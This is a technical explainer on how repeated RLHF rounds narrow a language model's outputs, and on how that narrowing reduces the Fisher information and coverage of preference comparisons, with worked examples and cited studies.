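# How feedback on a model's own outputs loses information as those outputs converge

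## Training on feedback about a model's own outputs, and why the outputs narrow

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions the way they want. In much of this further training, the model responds to a prompt, a person or a program judges the responses, and an update makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. When people supply the judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can pick the one they prefer even though there is no answer key.

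Leading developers now put a single model through many rounds of such training. Each round changes the model and therefore the answers judged in the next round. The answers tend to become less varied, and judgments of near-identical answers are poor evidence of what the judges want.

### One round of the loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a given prompt. An *evaluator* judges the responses, and can be a person, another model or an automatic check. A *comparison* is one judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Comparisons are more common than marks out of ten because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options.

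The textbook version of the loop, in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has these steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Ask the evaluator which is better, and add the result to a dataset that already holds every earlier comparison.
3. Fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, to the whole dataset.
4. Update the policy so that it favours high-scoring responses, then return to step 1 with the updated policy.

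Dong and colleagues collect a large batch of comparisons in each round. Because human labels are expensive, they replace the evaluator with a trained preference model, so the loop can run without people.

The scores in step 3 rest on an assumption about how evaluators choose, the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and σ is the logistic function. When the scores are equal, the evaluator picks each response with probability 0.5. A gap of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 0.62, a gap of 1 to 0.73 and a gap of 3 to 0.95. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression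 on reward differences. Only these differences affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes none of them.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeated training rounds for conversational characters in a live product, describes two reward models, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. One scores each response separately, and its scores guide the policy's training. The other reads both responses together and predicts which one is preferred.

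Real evaluators do not quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. It implies that preferences never form a cycle, but Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence that human preferences sometimes do, especially when the labels pool many people. They also cite an accuracy of only about 70% for fitted Bradley–Terry models. In their own test, a model that predicted the winner directly was 94.8% accurate on reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same starting model and data. The two differed little on other comparisons. Bradley–Terry scores are therefore a useful approximation, but some of their errors are unrelated to the narrowing of outputs.

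Step 4 does not simply chase the score. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The *reference policy* is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, as the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's own responses. Training penalizes this divergence with weight β, so a small β permits large moves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to maintain diversity and stop the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

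The same work introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The penalised problem above has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward of a response as β log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels. This leaves the loss −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]), where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. DPO began as a method for a fixed dataset, but Dong and colleagues use it as the update inside the loop.

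*On-policy feedback* means judgments of responses sampled from the current policy. Judgments of any other responses, such as those from earlier versions, other models or people, are *off-policy feedback*. A comparison that is on-policy when the evaluator makes it becomes off-policy once the policy changes, so by the tenth round most of the accumulated dataset is off-policy. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 training runs in which the policy's responses were, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. They conclude that a dataset collected before training is unlikely to be enough for finding the best policy. This is the main argument for collecting fresh comparisons every round.

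### Why the policy narrows

The exact solution of the penalised problem is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Lambert derives it in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β leaves the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which the policy should now make as small as possible. Moving r/β inside the logarithm, and dividing by Z so that the result is a proper distribution, turns the expression into KL(π ‖ π*) minus the constant log Z. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the policy can do no better than match π*.

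Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 0.9966 | 0.0034 | about 1 in 133,000 |

At β = 1 the weights before normalising are 0.6 × e = 1.63, 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49 and 0.1, and the policy still gives all three responses fairly often. At β = 0.1 the exponents are ten times as large, so the weights become about 13,216, 44.5 and 0.1, and A gets nearly all the probability. This concentration of the policy's probability on fewer, more similar responses is *narrowing*. It happens here with the same rewards in both rows and without any optimiser error.

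GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their whole diagnosis on this point. Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

A linear difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. They describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal responses more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The three-response example uses β = 0.1, which is mild by comparison.

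How much the policy narrows depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β. Under Bradley–Terry, those gaps reflect how consistently evaluators choose, so evaluators who agree more reliably produce larger gaps and, at the same β, a narrower policy. Repeated rounds of training can have the same effect as a small β. If developers measure the penalty in each round from the latest policy instead of the original model, the exponents add up. With unchanged rewards, ten such rounds at β = 1 produce exactly the β = 0.1 row of the table.

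A response can have a probability above zero and still be too rare to appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response a probability above zero, provided the reference policy does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, and C in the table satisfies it, but C has a probability of 1 in 133,000, so it probably won't appear in ten thousand samples.

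Equal rewards do not restore variety either. When r(y₁) = r(y₂), the last term of the ratio formula vanishes and the two responses keep their reference ratio, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, which they trained to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula explains the preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, since equal rewards should have kept 1 ahead. Chance differences in which answers came up early probably pushed those runs towards 2, so training can narrow a policy further than its stated objective requires.

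*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for this. A real network often cannot represent π* exactly, so training has to end at a policy the network can represent. When β is small, any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training drifts towards policies that are nearly always right but much less varied than π*. The paper predicts this loss of variety but gives no figure for its size.

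Raising β strengthens the KL penalty, which helps preserve diversity. In the experiments in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the diversity of responses fell continuously without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems. This tradeoff seemed worthwhile only when the starting model was already reasonably capable, because the penalty keeps a policy trained from a weak model close to that model's bad answers.

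### When the learned reward is wrong

C's reward of 0 is an estimate, and it is less reliable than A's because even the reference policy produces C only one time in ten. Ye and colleagues describe learned preferences as only locally accurate, meaning that they are reliable for responses like those in the data but often poor for responses further away. If the learned rewards were right, C would be rare because evaluators dislike it, and narrowing would do little harm beyond reducing variety.

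Suppose the evaluators' true reward for C is 1.5, higher than A's. The optimum at β = 0.1 would then give C a probability of 96%, but the policy trained on the mistaken reward gives it a probability of 1 in 133,000.

The opposite mistake would be much easier to fix. If the reward model overrated C, the policy would produce more of it, evaluators would reject it, and the next fit would lower its score. An underrated response drops out of the sample instead, and its score stays wrong unless comparisons of other responses happen to shift it. (They may, since a neural reward model generalises from one response to another, but nothing makes the shift go the right way.)

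Narrow sampling has the advantage of concentrating labels on the responses the model actually gives. In the theoretical analysis in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a first round of training on well-chosen data yields a policy that already covers the best responses well. Sampling from that policy then makes the reward estimates accurate for the responses the best policy is likely to give.

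### Two separate losses

Narrowing can damage the feedback in two ways, and they call for different measurements and different remedies.

One is a *loss of information per comparison*. As the two sampled responses become more alike, the evaluator's choice between them provides less information. In the example at β = 0.1, both samples are A in 99.3% of pairs, and comparing A with itself provides none. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) documents the effect in a loop where one model both writes and judges the responses. Over successive rounds, the internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses converged. The paper derives a bound under which the DPO gradient, which updates the policy, shrinks towards zero as the distance between those representations does. Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown parameter, quantifies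 this loss.

The other is a *loss of coverage*, where coverage means how much probability the sampling source gives to the responses one needs to learn about. Some responses may never enter a comparison. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if a high-quality response is absent from the comparisons, DPO training provides no signal that moves the policy towards it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls it "coverage collapse" when a policy that trains on its own samples loses the coverage its starting model had.

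Either loss can occur without the other. A policy that splits evenly between two very different responses gives the evaluator a real choice in half of all pairs, but leaves every other response untested. More labels can make up for weak comparisons, because about 1 pair in 150 at β = 0.1 still compares A with B, and enough of these pairs will show which one evaluators prefer. More labels help far less with coverage, because at the same β an operator would have to collect about 66,000 pairs, on average, to see C once.

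## Calculating how much a comparison tells you

The Fisher information of a single comparison is simplest to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response:

r(y) = w · φ(y)

Here φ(y) is a list of numbers, each describing one feature of response y, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. If the features are detail and humour, the weights represent how much evaluators care about each. Fitting the reward model means estimating those weights from comparisons. A reward model built from a language model comes close to this form, because its extra layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal state. In Llama 70B, that state is a list of 8,192 numbers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

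### The information in one comparison

Write d = φ(y₁) − φ(y₂) for the feature difference between the two responses. Their reward gap is w · d, so under the Bradley–Terry model the evaluator picks y₁ with probability p = σ(w · d). Let a be 1 if the evaluator picks y₁ and 0 otherwise. The log of the probability of the recorded choice is

a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to the weights works out to (a − p)d. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. At the true weights the slope averages zero, so a small variance means that it is almost always close to zero. Slightly different weights would then explain the label about equally well. The outcome a has variance p(1 − p), as any yes-or-no outcome does, which gives

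I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The outer product d dᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ × dⱼ. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same formula to score candidate pairs before anyone labels them.

Information from separate comparisons adds up. With many comparisons, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the standard error for a single feature is about 1/√(total information). Each comparison gives information only along its own d. If two responses differ only in humour, labels on that pair can't show how much evaluators value detail, however many are collected.

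The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the label is. Its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5, when the evaluator is equally likely to pick either response. At a reward gap of 5, the better response wins 99.3% of the time and p(1 − p) is about 0.0066, so each label provides about 1/38 as much information as it would at p = 0.5 with the same d. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player's ability.

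The feature difference matters even more, because it enters the formula twice. At p = 0.5, a difference of 1 in a single feature gives information of 0.25 per label, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025, so shrinking d tenfold cuts the information a hundredfold. After 100 labels, the standard error of the weight is 0.2 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The second pair would need 10,000 labels to reach 0.2.

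In practice the two factors often pull against each other, since responses that differ more also tend to differ more in reward. Suppose there is one feature and its true weight is 1, so that the feature difference equals the reward gap:

| Feature difference | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
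| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the evaluator picks the better response 92% of the time. A larger gap also makes the label more predictable, and beyond 2.4 this loses more information than the larger gap adds. Shen, Sun and Ton likewise recommend varied responses with moderate reward differences.

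### Two kinds of near-tie

An evaluator may have no clear favourite because the responses are nearly identical, or because they are very different but equally good. In both cases the label is about equally likely to favour either response, but the amount of information it provides can differ greatly.

In the earlier example of detail and humour, evaluators might give each feature a weight of 1. One pair consists of near-copies, where the first response has 0.1 more detail and 0.1 less humour, so d = (0.1, −0.1). In the other pair, the first response is thorough and dry and the second is brief and funny, so d = (2, −2). The reward gap is zero for both pairs, so p is exactly 0.5. But the feature difference is 20 times as large in the second pair, so each label on it is 400 times as informative.

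Even when evaluators split evenly, the operator learns how much detail they would give up for humour. Before labelling, the operator doesn't know whether they would give up a lot of detail for a joke. If they did, the funny response would win most of its contests, so an even split rules that out. After 100 labels on the contrasting pair, the operator knows the difference between the two weights with a standard error of 0.1. The same number of labels on the near-copies gives a standard error of 2, because even a strong taste for humour would barely have changed the split.

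Label uncertainty alone therefore cannot measure informativeness. One common selection rule sends evaluators the pairs whose predicted p is closest to 0.5, regardless of d. Shen, Sun and Ton tested it alongside seven others on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, all the methods improved, and this one improved most. It plausibly improved most because responses to different prompts are rarely near-copies, so the rule could no longer select mostly near-copies. Rules based on Fisher information still did better.

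Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties in reward are the pairs worth querying. They seem to disagree because their goal is to predict the right winner of every pair, not to estimate the weights accurately. Suppose existing labels place one pair's reward gap between 1 and 4 and another's between −0.3 and 0.5. The first pair has the more uncertain gap but already has a clear winner, so Zhao and Jun would query the second.

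They rank each pair by the uncertainty in its gap divided by the size of the gap. Halving d, the difference between the two responses, halves both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged, so similarity alone does not raise a pair's rank. Even when the winner between two near-copies matters, the formula favours labelling a different pair whose responses differ in the same direction but by more. With a linear reward model, the answer for that pair also applies to the near-copies.

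### Averaging over what the policy samples

In the basic training loop, the two responses are independent draws from the policy. Let μ be the average of φ(y) under the policy, and let Σ be the policy's feature covariance, which records how much its responses vary in each feature and how the features vary together. Expanding d dᵀ and taking the average gives

E[d dᵀ] = 2(E[φφᵀ] − μμᵀ) = 2Σ

This is the matrix version of a familiar fact, that the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses it to connect errors in predicted preferences to errors in the weights. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4,

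average information per comparison ≤ ¼ × 2Σ = ½Σ

The inequality holds for every feature and every weighted combination of features. As the policy converges on one response, Σ goes to zero, and so does the information in each comparison, however careful the evaluators are.

The bound is a fair estimate when rewards are close together. If no gap exceeds 1, p(1 − p) is at least 0.197, so the average information is at least 79% of the bound. An operator can then estimate the information in a batch from the spread of its features before paying for labels.

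In the three-response example, a single feature with values 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C and a weight of 1 reproduces the rewards. Under the reference policy, the feature's variance is 0.1125, so the bound on the average information per comparison is 0.056. The exact average is 0.048. Under the β = 0.1 policy, the bound is 0.00042 and the exact average is 0.00040. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes about 520 labels under the reference policy and about 63,000 under the β = 0.1 policy.

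Sharing one feature helps here, because a contest between any two of the responses is then evidence about all three. If each response has its own separate score, the operator needs contests between particular responses. A hundred contests between A and B would estimate their gap of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.21, enough to be fairly confident that A is better. The chance that a sampled pair contains both is twice the product of their probabilities, or 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 under the reference policy, so 100 contests need about 278 sampled pairs. The other entries follow in the same way:

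| Average number of sampled pairs for 100 contests | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 278 | 307 | 14,900 |
| A against C | 833 | 1,520 | 6.7 million |
| B against C | 1,670 | 5,010 | 2 billion |

Nearly all of the 14,900 pairs compare A with itself. The operator could discard those before an evaluator sees them, and would then pay to generate 14,900 pairs but to label only about 100. Generating a response is usually much cheaper than getting a human judgment, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) builds on this difference in cost. Real near-copies differ by a few words, though, so a filter has to measure d instead of looking for exact matches. Filtering also does little for C, which would still take millions of samples.

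The bound may not hold when responses come from more than one source. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) analyses experiments that compare several policies at once, and treats evaluators as equally likely to choose any option. The approximate information has one part from variation within each policy and another from differences between the policies' averages. Two models that have each converged on a single response can therefore still produce an informative comparison if those responses differ.

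### When low information matters

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, when batches are large enough, data sampled from the current policy become *more* informative from round to round. This only appears to contradict the points above. The proof measures information relative to the target, the policy training is meant to reach, and the current policy's responses come to vary in the same ways as the target's.

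The proof assumes that the target varies in every feature direction, with a variance of at least λ. The bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to 1/λ, so a target with a tenth of the variance needs about ten times as many labels for the same guarantee, other things being equal. A small β also makes the target narrow, so the guarantee is weakest for heavily narrowed policies, where an operator would most want it.

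Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds contain a sum over directions in feature space. Each term is how strongly the best policy's probabilities depend on a direction, divided by how much the labelled pairs vary along it. Up to a constant, the shortfall is this sum divided by the number of labels. A lack of variation along a direction therefore increases the shortfall more when the best policy depends strongly on that direction.

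In one of their simulations, the starting model concentrated on a few responses and the true rewards were close together. Drawing pairs in proportion to the model's probabilities produced poor policies that hardly improved with more labels. Choosing uniformly among all the pairs produced better policies that kept improving. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so inconsistent evaluators cannot explain the difference.

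### Measuring the information in a dataset

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made an early attempt to measure the information content of existing preference data. They used a small, general-purpose text model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then computed the cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They called a pair "high information" if its similarity was below 0.8.

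By this measure, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which both responses come from models of the same family, had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. Similar pairs outnumbered dissimilar ones even in data from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, where users compare a wide range of models.

Shen, Sharma and Qin then trained reward models on high-information pairs and on random samples of the same size. A model with 350 million parameters was often more accurate when trained on the high-information pairs. The choice of pairs made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. They suggest that a text model with at most 33 million parameters may measure similarity poorly for much larger reward models, or that the value of a pair depends on the model trained on it.

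The Fisher formula suggests another reason: cosine similarity is a proxy for d but ignores p(1 − p), so a "high information" pair may be an excellent answer next to a very poor one. Selecting for dissimilarity probably brings in more pairs with an obvious winner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

The datasets may also have contained more labels than the larger models needed. In a separate test, Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. At a near-tie, random swaps at that rate multiply a label's Fisher information by (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 0.16, an 84% loss. Yet in most cases the reward models kept at least 90% of their accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, but accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on which response scores higher. So a reward model can be accurate while the sizes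 of its reward gaps, which determine how far the policy moves, are badly wrong.

The lowest figure in that test was for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which kept 79% of its accuracy with Anthropic's data, compared with 93% for UltraFeedback. One would expect this gap if similar pairs contain less spare information, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Shen, Sharma and Qin also measured redundancy directly, by training on growing fractions of each dataset. Depending on the model, 10–25% of Anthropic's data was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of it. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, it took at least half. This method takes more computing than a similarity score, but it tests the reward model that the operator plans to use.

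### Limits of the linear calculation

Real reward models are not linear in fixed features, so Han and colleagues replace φ(y) with the gradient of the response's score, which measures how much the score would change if each of the network's parameters moved slightly. Two responses are then near-copies if every small parameter change would shift their scores by the same amount. The gradients depend on the current parameters, so the result is reliable only for parameters close to the current ones.

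Shen, Sun and Ton more simply treat the output of the network's last hidden layer as φ(y). They retrain the whole reward model after each batch of labels, which changes the features. An operator who adds up information over several rounds should therefore recompute d for the old pairs, because the earlier totals were calculated from the old features. Shen, Sun and Ton think the approach works because the text representations they start from are already close to linear in reward, and warn that it depends on those representations being good. Liu, Shi and Sun note that nobody has fully studied how accurate such local approximations are for deep networks.

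Features can also omit differences that evaluators notice. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in one digit and have nearly identical features, so the calculation would estimate that comparing them provides almost no information. Yet an evaluator who checks the answer will pick the correct one nearly every time. Before discarding similar pairs, an operator should have evaluators judge a small random sample of them. If the evaluators agree strongly on pairs that the model rates as near-ties, the features omit something the evaluators are using to choose.

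The operator also has to estimate p from the current reward model, which causes a similar problem. If the model predicts a reward gap of 5 between responses that evaluators actually like equally, the estimate understates the information in the comparison by a factor of 38. A selection rule that uses this estimate will then skip the pair, even though comparing the two responses could correct the error.

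Evaluators also differ in consistency. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common model that multiplies the reward gap by a number c for each evaluator, which is larger for people whose choices follow the rewards more closely. Including c in the derivation multiplies the information by c², apart from its effect on p. At a near-tie, an evaluator whose c is half as large provides a quarter of the information, so four of their labels replace one from the more consistent evaluator.

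## Finding which preferences the feedback leaves undetermined

More labels reduce a standard error only if the comparisons carry some information about the quantity being estimated. If they carry none, reward functions that imply very different preferences can fit all the feedback equally well, no matter how many labels there are. Statisticians then say that the data do not *identify* the reward.

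### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose a policy only gives responses A and B to a prompt. One reward function scores A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, which makes C the worst response. Another scores them at 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which makes C the best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both functions predict that A beats B 62% of the time, so comparisons between A and B can't distinguish the two functions, however many are collected.

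Comparisons determine every reward gap between responses to a prompt only if they link all the responses, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If evaluators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across those pairs, adding 5 to the scores of C and D fits the data equally well but may completely change which policy maximises the reward. Adding the same amount to every score for the prompt doesn't change that policy. When evaluators compare pairs drawn independently from one policy, the comparisons eventually link all the responses it can give. Pooled datasets may lack these links if each dataset only compares a single model's outputs with each other.

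Suppose the true reward is among the candidates, and one candidate perfectly predicts the evaluators' choices on pairs from the reference policy. Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that this candidate equals the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on every response the reference policy can give. The proof doesn't cover other responses. Training with a KL penalty doesn't use their rewards, because it only reweights what the reference policy already produces. Their rewards matter when someone replaces the reference policy or uses the reward model to rank another model's answers.

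### Making the list

A language model gives almost every string some positive probability, so very few preferences are unidentified in the strict sense. The practical task is to find which preferences a given number of labels leaves undetermined.

If a model produces a response with probability q, the chance that it never appears in N sampled pairs is (1 − q)^(2N), or about e^(−2Nq). This is about 5% when q = 1.5/N. With 10,000 pairs, a response that makes up 0.015% of the output has a 1 in 20 chance of never appearing, and rarer responses are more likely to be missing.

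An operator can count types of response, such as refusals, worked solutions and replies that begin with a question to the user, rather than exact strings, because nearly any particular long answer is rare. Candidate types can come from the reference policy, earlier versions of the model, other models and people. The operator then lists every type that is absent from the compared pairs or that evaluators compared only with responses of the same type.

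Missing feature directions are easier to find, because the information formula already contains them. Add up p(1 − p) d dᵀ over all the labelled pairs and call the total M. A direction v is undetermined if v · d = 0 for every pair, because the weights w and w + cv then give each pair the same reward gap, for any number c. These directions are the eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalue is zero, and standard software will compute them. (An eigenvector is a direction that M only stretches or shrinks. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which here is the information collected along it.)

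For example, suppose the policy's longer answers always contain proportionally more detail, so that every pair has d = (t, t) for some t. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. A weight of 0 on length and 1 on detail fits exactly as well as 1 on length and 0 on detail, and the undetermined direction is (1, −1). But these two sets of weights score a long answer with no detail very differently, and training with the second set would teach the policy to pad its answers.

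If the true weights are 0 and 1, a thousand such labels with t = 1 estimate their sum with a standard error of about 0.07, but give no information about how it is split between them. Ten more comparisons, between answers that differ by 1 in length alone, would estimate the length weight with a standard error of about 0.63, with or without the first thousand labels.

Each label adds information along at most one direction, so 5,000 labels leave at least 3,192 of Llama 70B's 8,192 feature directions undetermined. Most of these probably don't matter, because natural responses may hardly differ along them. But the fitted reward model still scores responses that do differ along them, using weights that come from its initialisation or from a penalty on large weights, and the score alone doesn't show that the labels left those weights undetermined.

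To check a particular pair, an operator can measure how much of its feature difference lies outside the span of the differences in the training data. If none does, the data determine the reward gap, but may not determine it precisely. Few eigenvalues in real data are exactly zero, but small ones still leave large errors. The standard error along an eigenvector is 1/√(eigenvalue), so an eigenvalue of 0.01 gives a standard error of 10, which is barely better than having no data because a gap of 3 already means 95% agreement.

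### A learner who chooses its own evidence

The list of undetermined preferences would shrink on its own if the policy kept varying in every direction. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a general version of the problem, in which a learner's own choices generate its data. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, they show that the learner typically stops varying its choices too soon, even though it has the right model and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

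In each period t, the learner picks an action xₜ, such as an advertising budget, and observes an outcome

yₜ = a + b xₜ + noise

where the noise is normal with variance 1. The learner knows neither the intercept a nor the slope b. It starts with a normal prior over both and chooses each action by a rule that depends on its current belief. Let Vₜ be its precision about the slope, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its belief about b. Then

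Vₜ = V₀ + A₀(x̄₀ − x̄ₜ)² + Σ (xⱼ − x̄ₜ)²

where the sum runs over all past actions and x̄ₜ is their average. V₀, A₀ and x̄₀ describe the prior, which enters the average like A₀ earlier observations centred on x̄₀. Apart from these prior terms, precision about the slope equals the accumulated variation of past actions. Repeating the average action adds nothing to it, although the learner still finds out more about the usual outcome of that action.

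Kaji and colleagues prove that the learner reaches the truth if and only if Vₜ grows without limit. This can happen even when actions converge, as long as they converge slowly. If the action in period t lies 1/√t from the average of earlier ones, it adds about 1/t to the precision, and the total grows without limit. If the distance is 1/t, all future periods together add at most about 1.64, so with a weak prior the standard error of the slope never falls below about 0.78.

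Whether the variation runs out depends on the learner's rule. Let h(a, b) be the action it would take if it were certain of a and b, and let h_a and h_b be the rates at which this action changes with each. The theorem requires the rule to be smooth near certainty and

h_b ≠ h × h_a

Raising the believed slope by a small amount s and lowering the believed intercept by h × s leaves the predicted outcome of the current action unchanged, so no amount of data from that action could favour either belief over the other. The condition requires that this change in belief still change the action. If the rule meets both requirements, complete learning has probability zero, and for almost all true values of a and b the learner's estimate of the slope settles on a wrong value.

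A responsive rule learns less because actions and beliefs affect each other. An action further from the average moves the belief more, which in turn moves the next action more. Each period therefore multiplies the distance from the average by roughly 1 plus a random term with mean zero. Repeated multiplication shrinks the distance, just as a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original amount. Smaller distances bring less information and smaller revisions, and the total information stays finite.

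Suppose an advertiser's average sales are a straight-line function of its budget, and its payoff is y − x²/2, where y is sales and x is the budget. It does best to set its budget equal to the slope of that line. If the true intercept and slope are both 10 but the advertiser believes they are 26 and 8, it spends 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Average sales at that budget are 10 + 10 × 8, also 90, so the advertiser sees no evidence that its belief is wrong. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers whose priors were centred on the truth and who differed only in their random noise. After 5,000 periods, their beliefs lay very close to the curve of such self-confirming combinations, with 56% overestimating the intercept and the other 44% underestimating it. Similarly, a reward model could pass a test on fresh samples from the current policy and still be wrong about other responses.

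Some rules avoid this problem. A learner that always aims for a fixed predicted outcome violates the condition, because a revision that leaves the prediction unchanged also leaves the action unchanged. From suitable starting beliefs, such a learner finds the truth with probability close to one. Its actions still converge, but slowly enough for the variation in them to accumulate.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) considers a learner who maximises the discounted value of all its future payoffs, and who therefore values information. When this learner is nearly certain, a small experiment lowers its payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the experiment's size, but the value of what the experiment reveals is just as small. The optimal plan therefore stays very close to a smooth rule and fails in the same way. This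 holds for every discount factor below one, so outside some special cases, any plan that finds the truth with positive probability is not optimal. Only an infinitely patient learner can explore long enough to find the truth without lowering its long-run average payoff. In one simulation with a true slope of 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, advertisers who began with beliefs concentrated near 0.5 and 1.5 had median estimates of 0.53 and 1.36 after 1,000 periods.

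Economists have known versions of this problem for decades. In 1974 Michael Rothschild modelled a shop testing prices as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines, and showed that even the best plan may settle permanently on the wrong price. In 1989 Kiefer and Nyarko studied optimal experimentation with an unknown linear relationship. Bandit strategies such as Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, have learning guarantees in suitable settings. Kaji and colleagues reconcile those guarantees with their own result by distinguishing the goal of eventually choosing the best action from that of maximising discounted payoffs along the way.

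### Where the comparison with language models fails

The economic learner chooses one action for each belief, whereas a language model samples its outputs. Kaji and colleagues note that any lasting mixture of different actions would identify both parameters. If β and the reference policy stay fixed, the best policy under the KL penalty is such a mixture. It keeps some variance in every feature direction in which the reference policy varies, so the total information grows in proportion to the number of labels. The theorem therefore does not show that an ordinary training loop stops before learning the true parameters.

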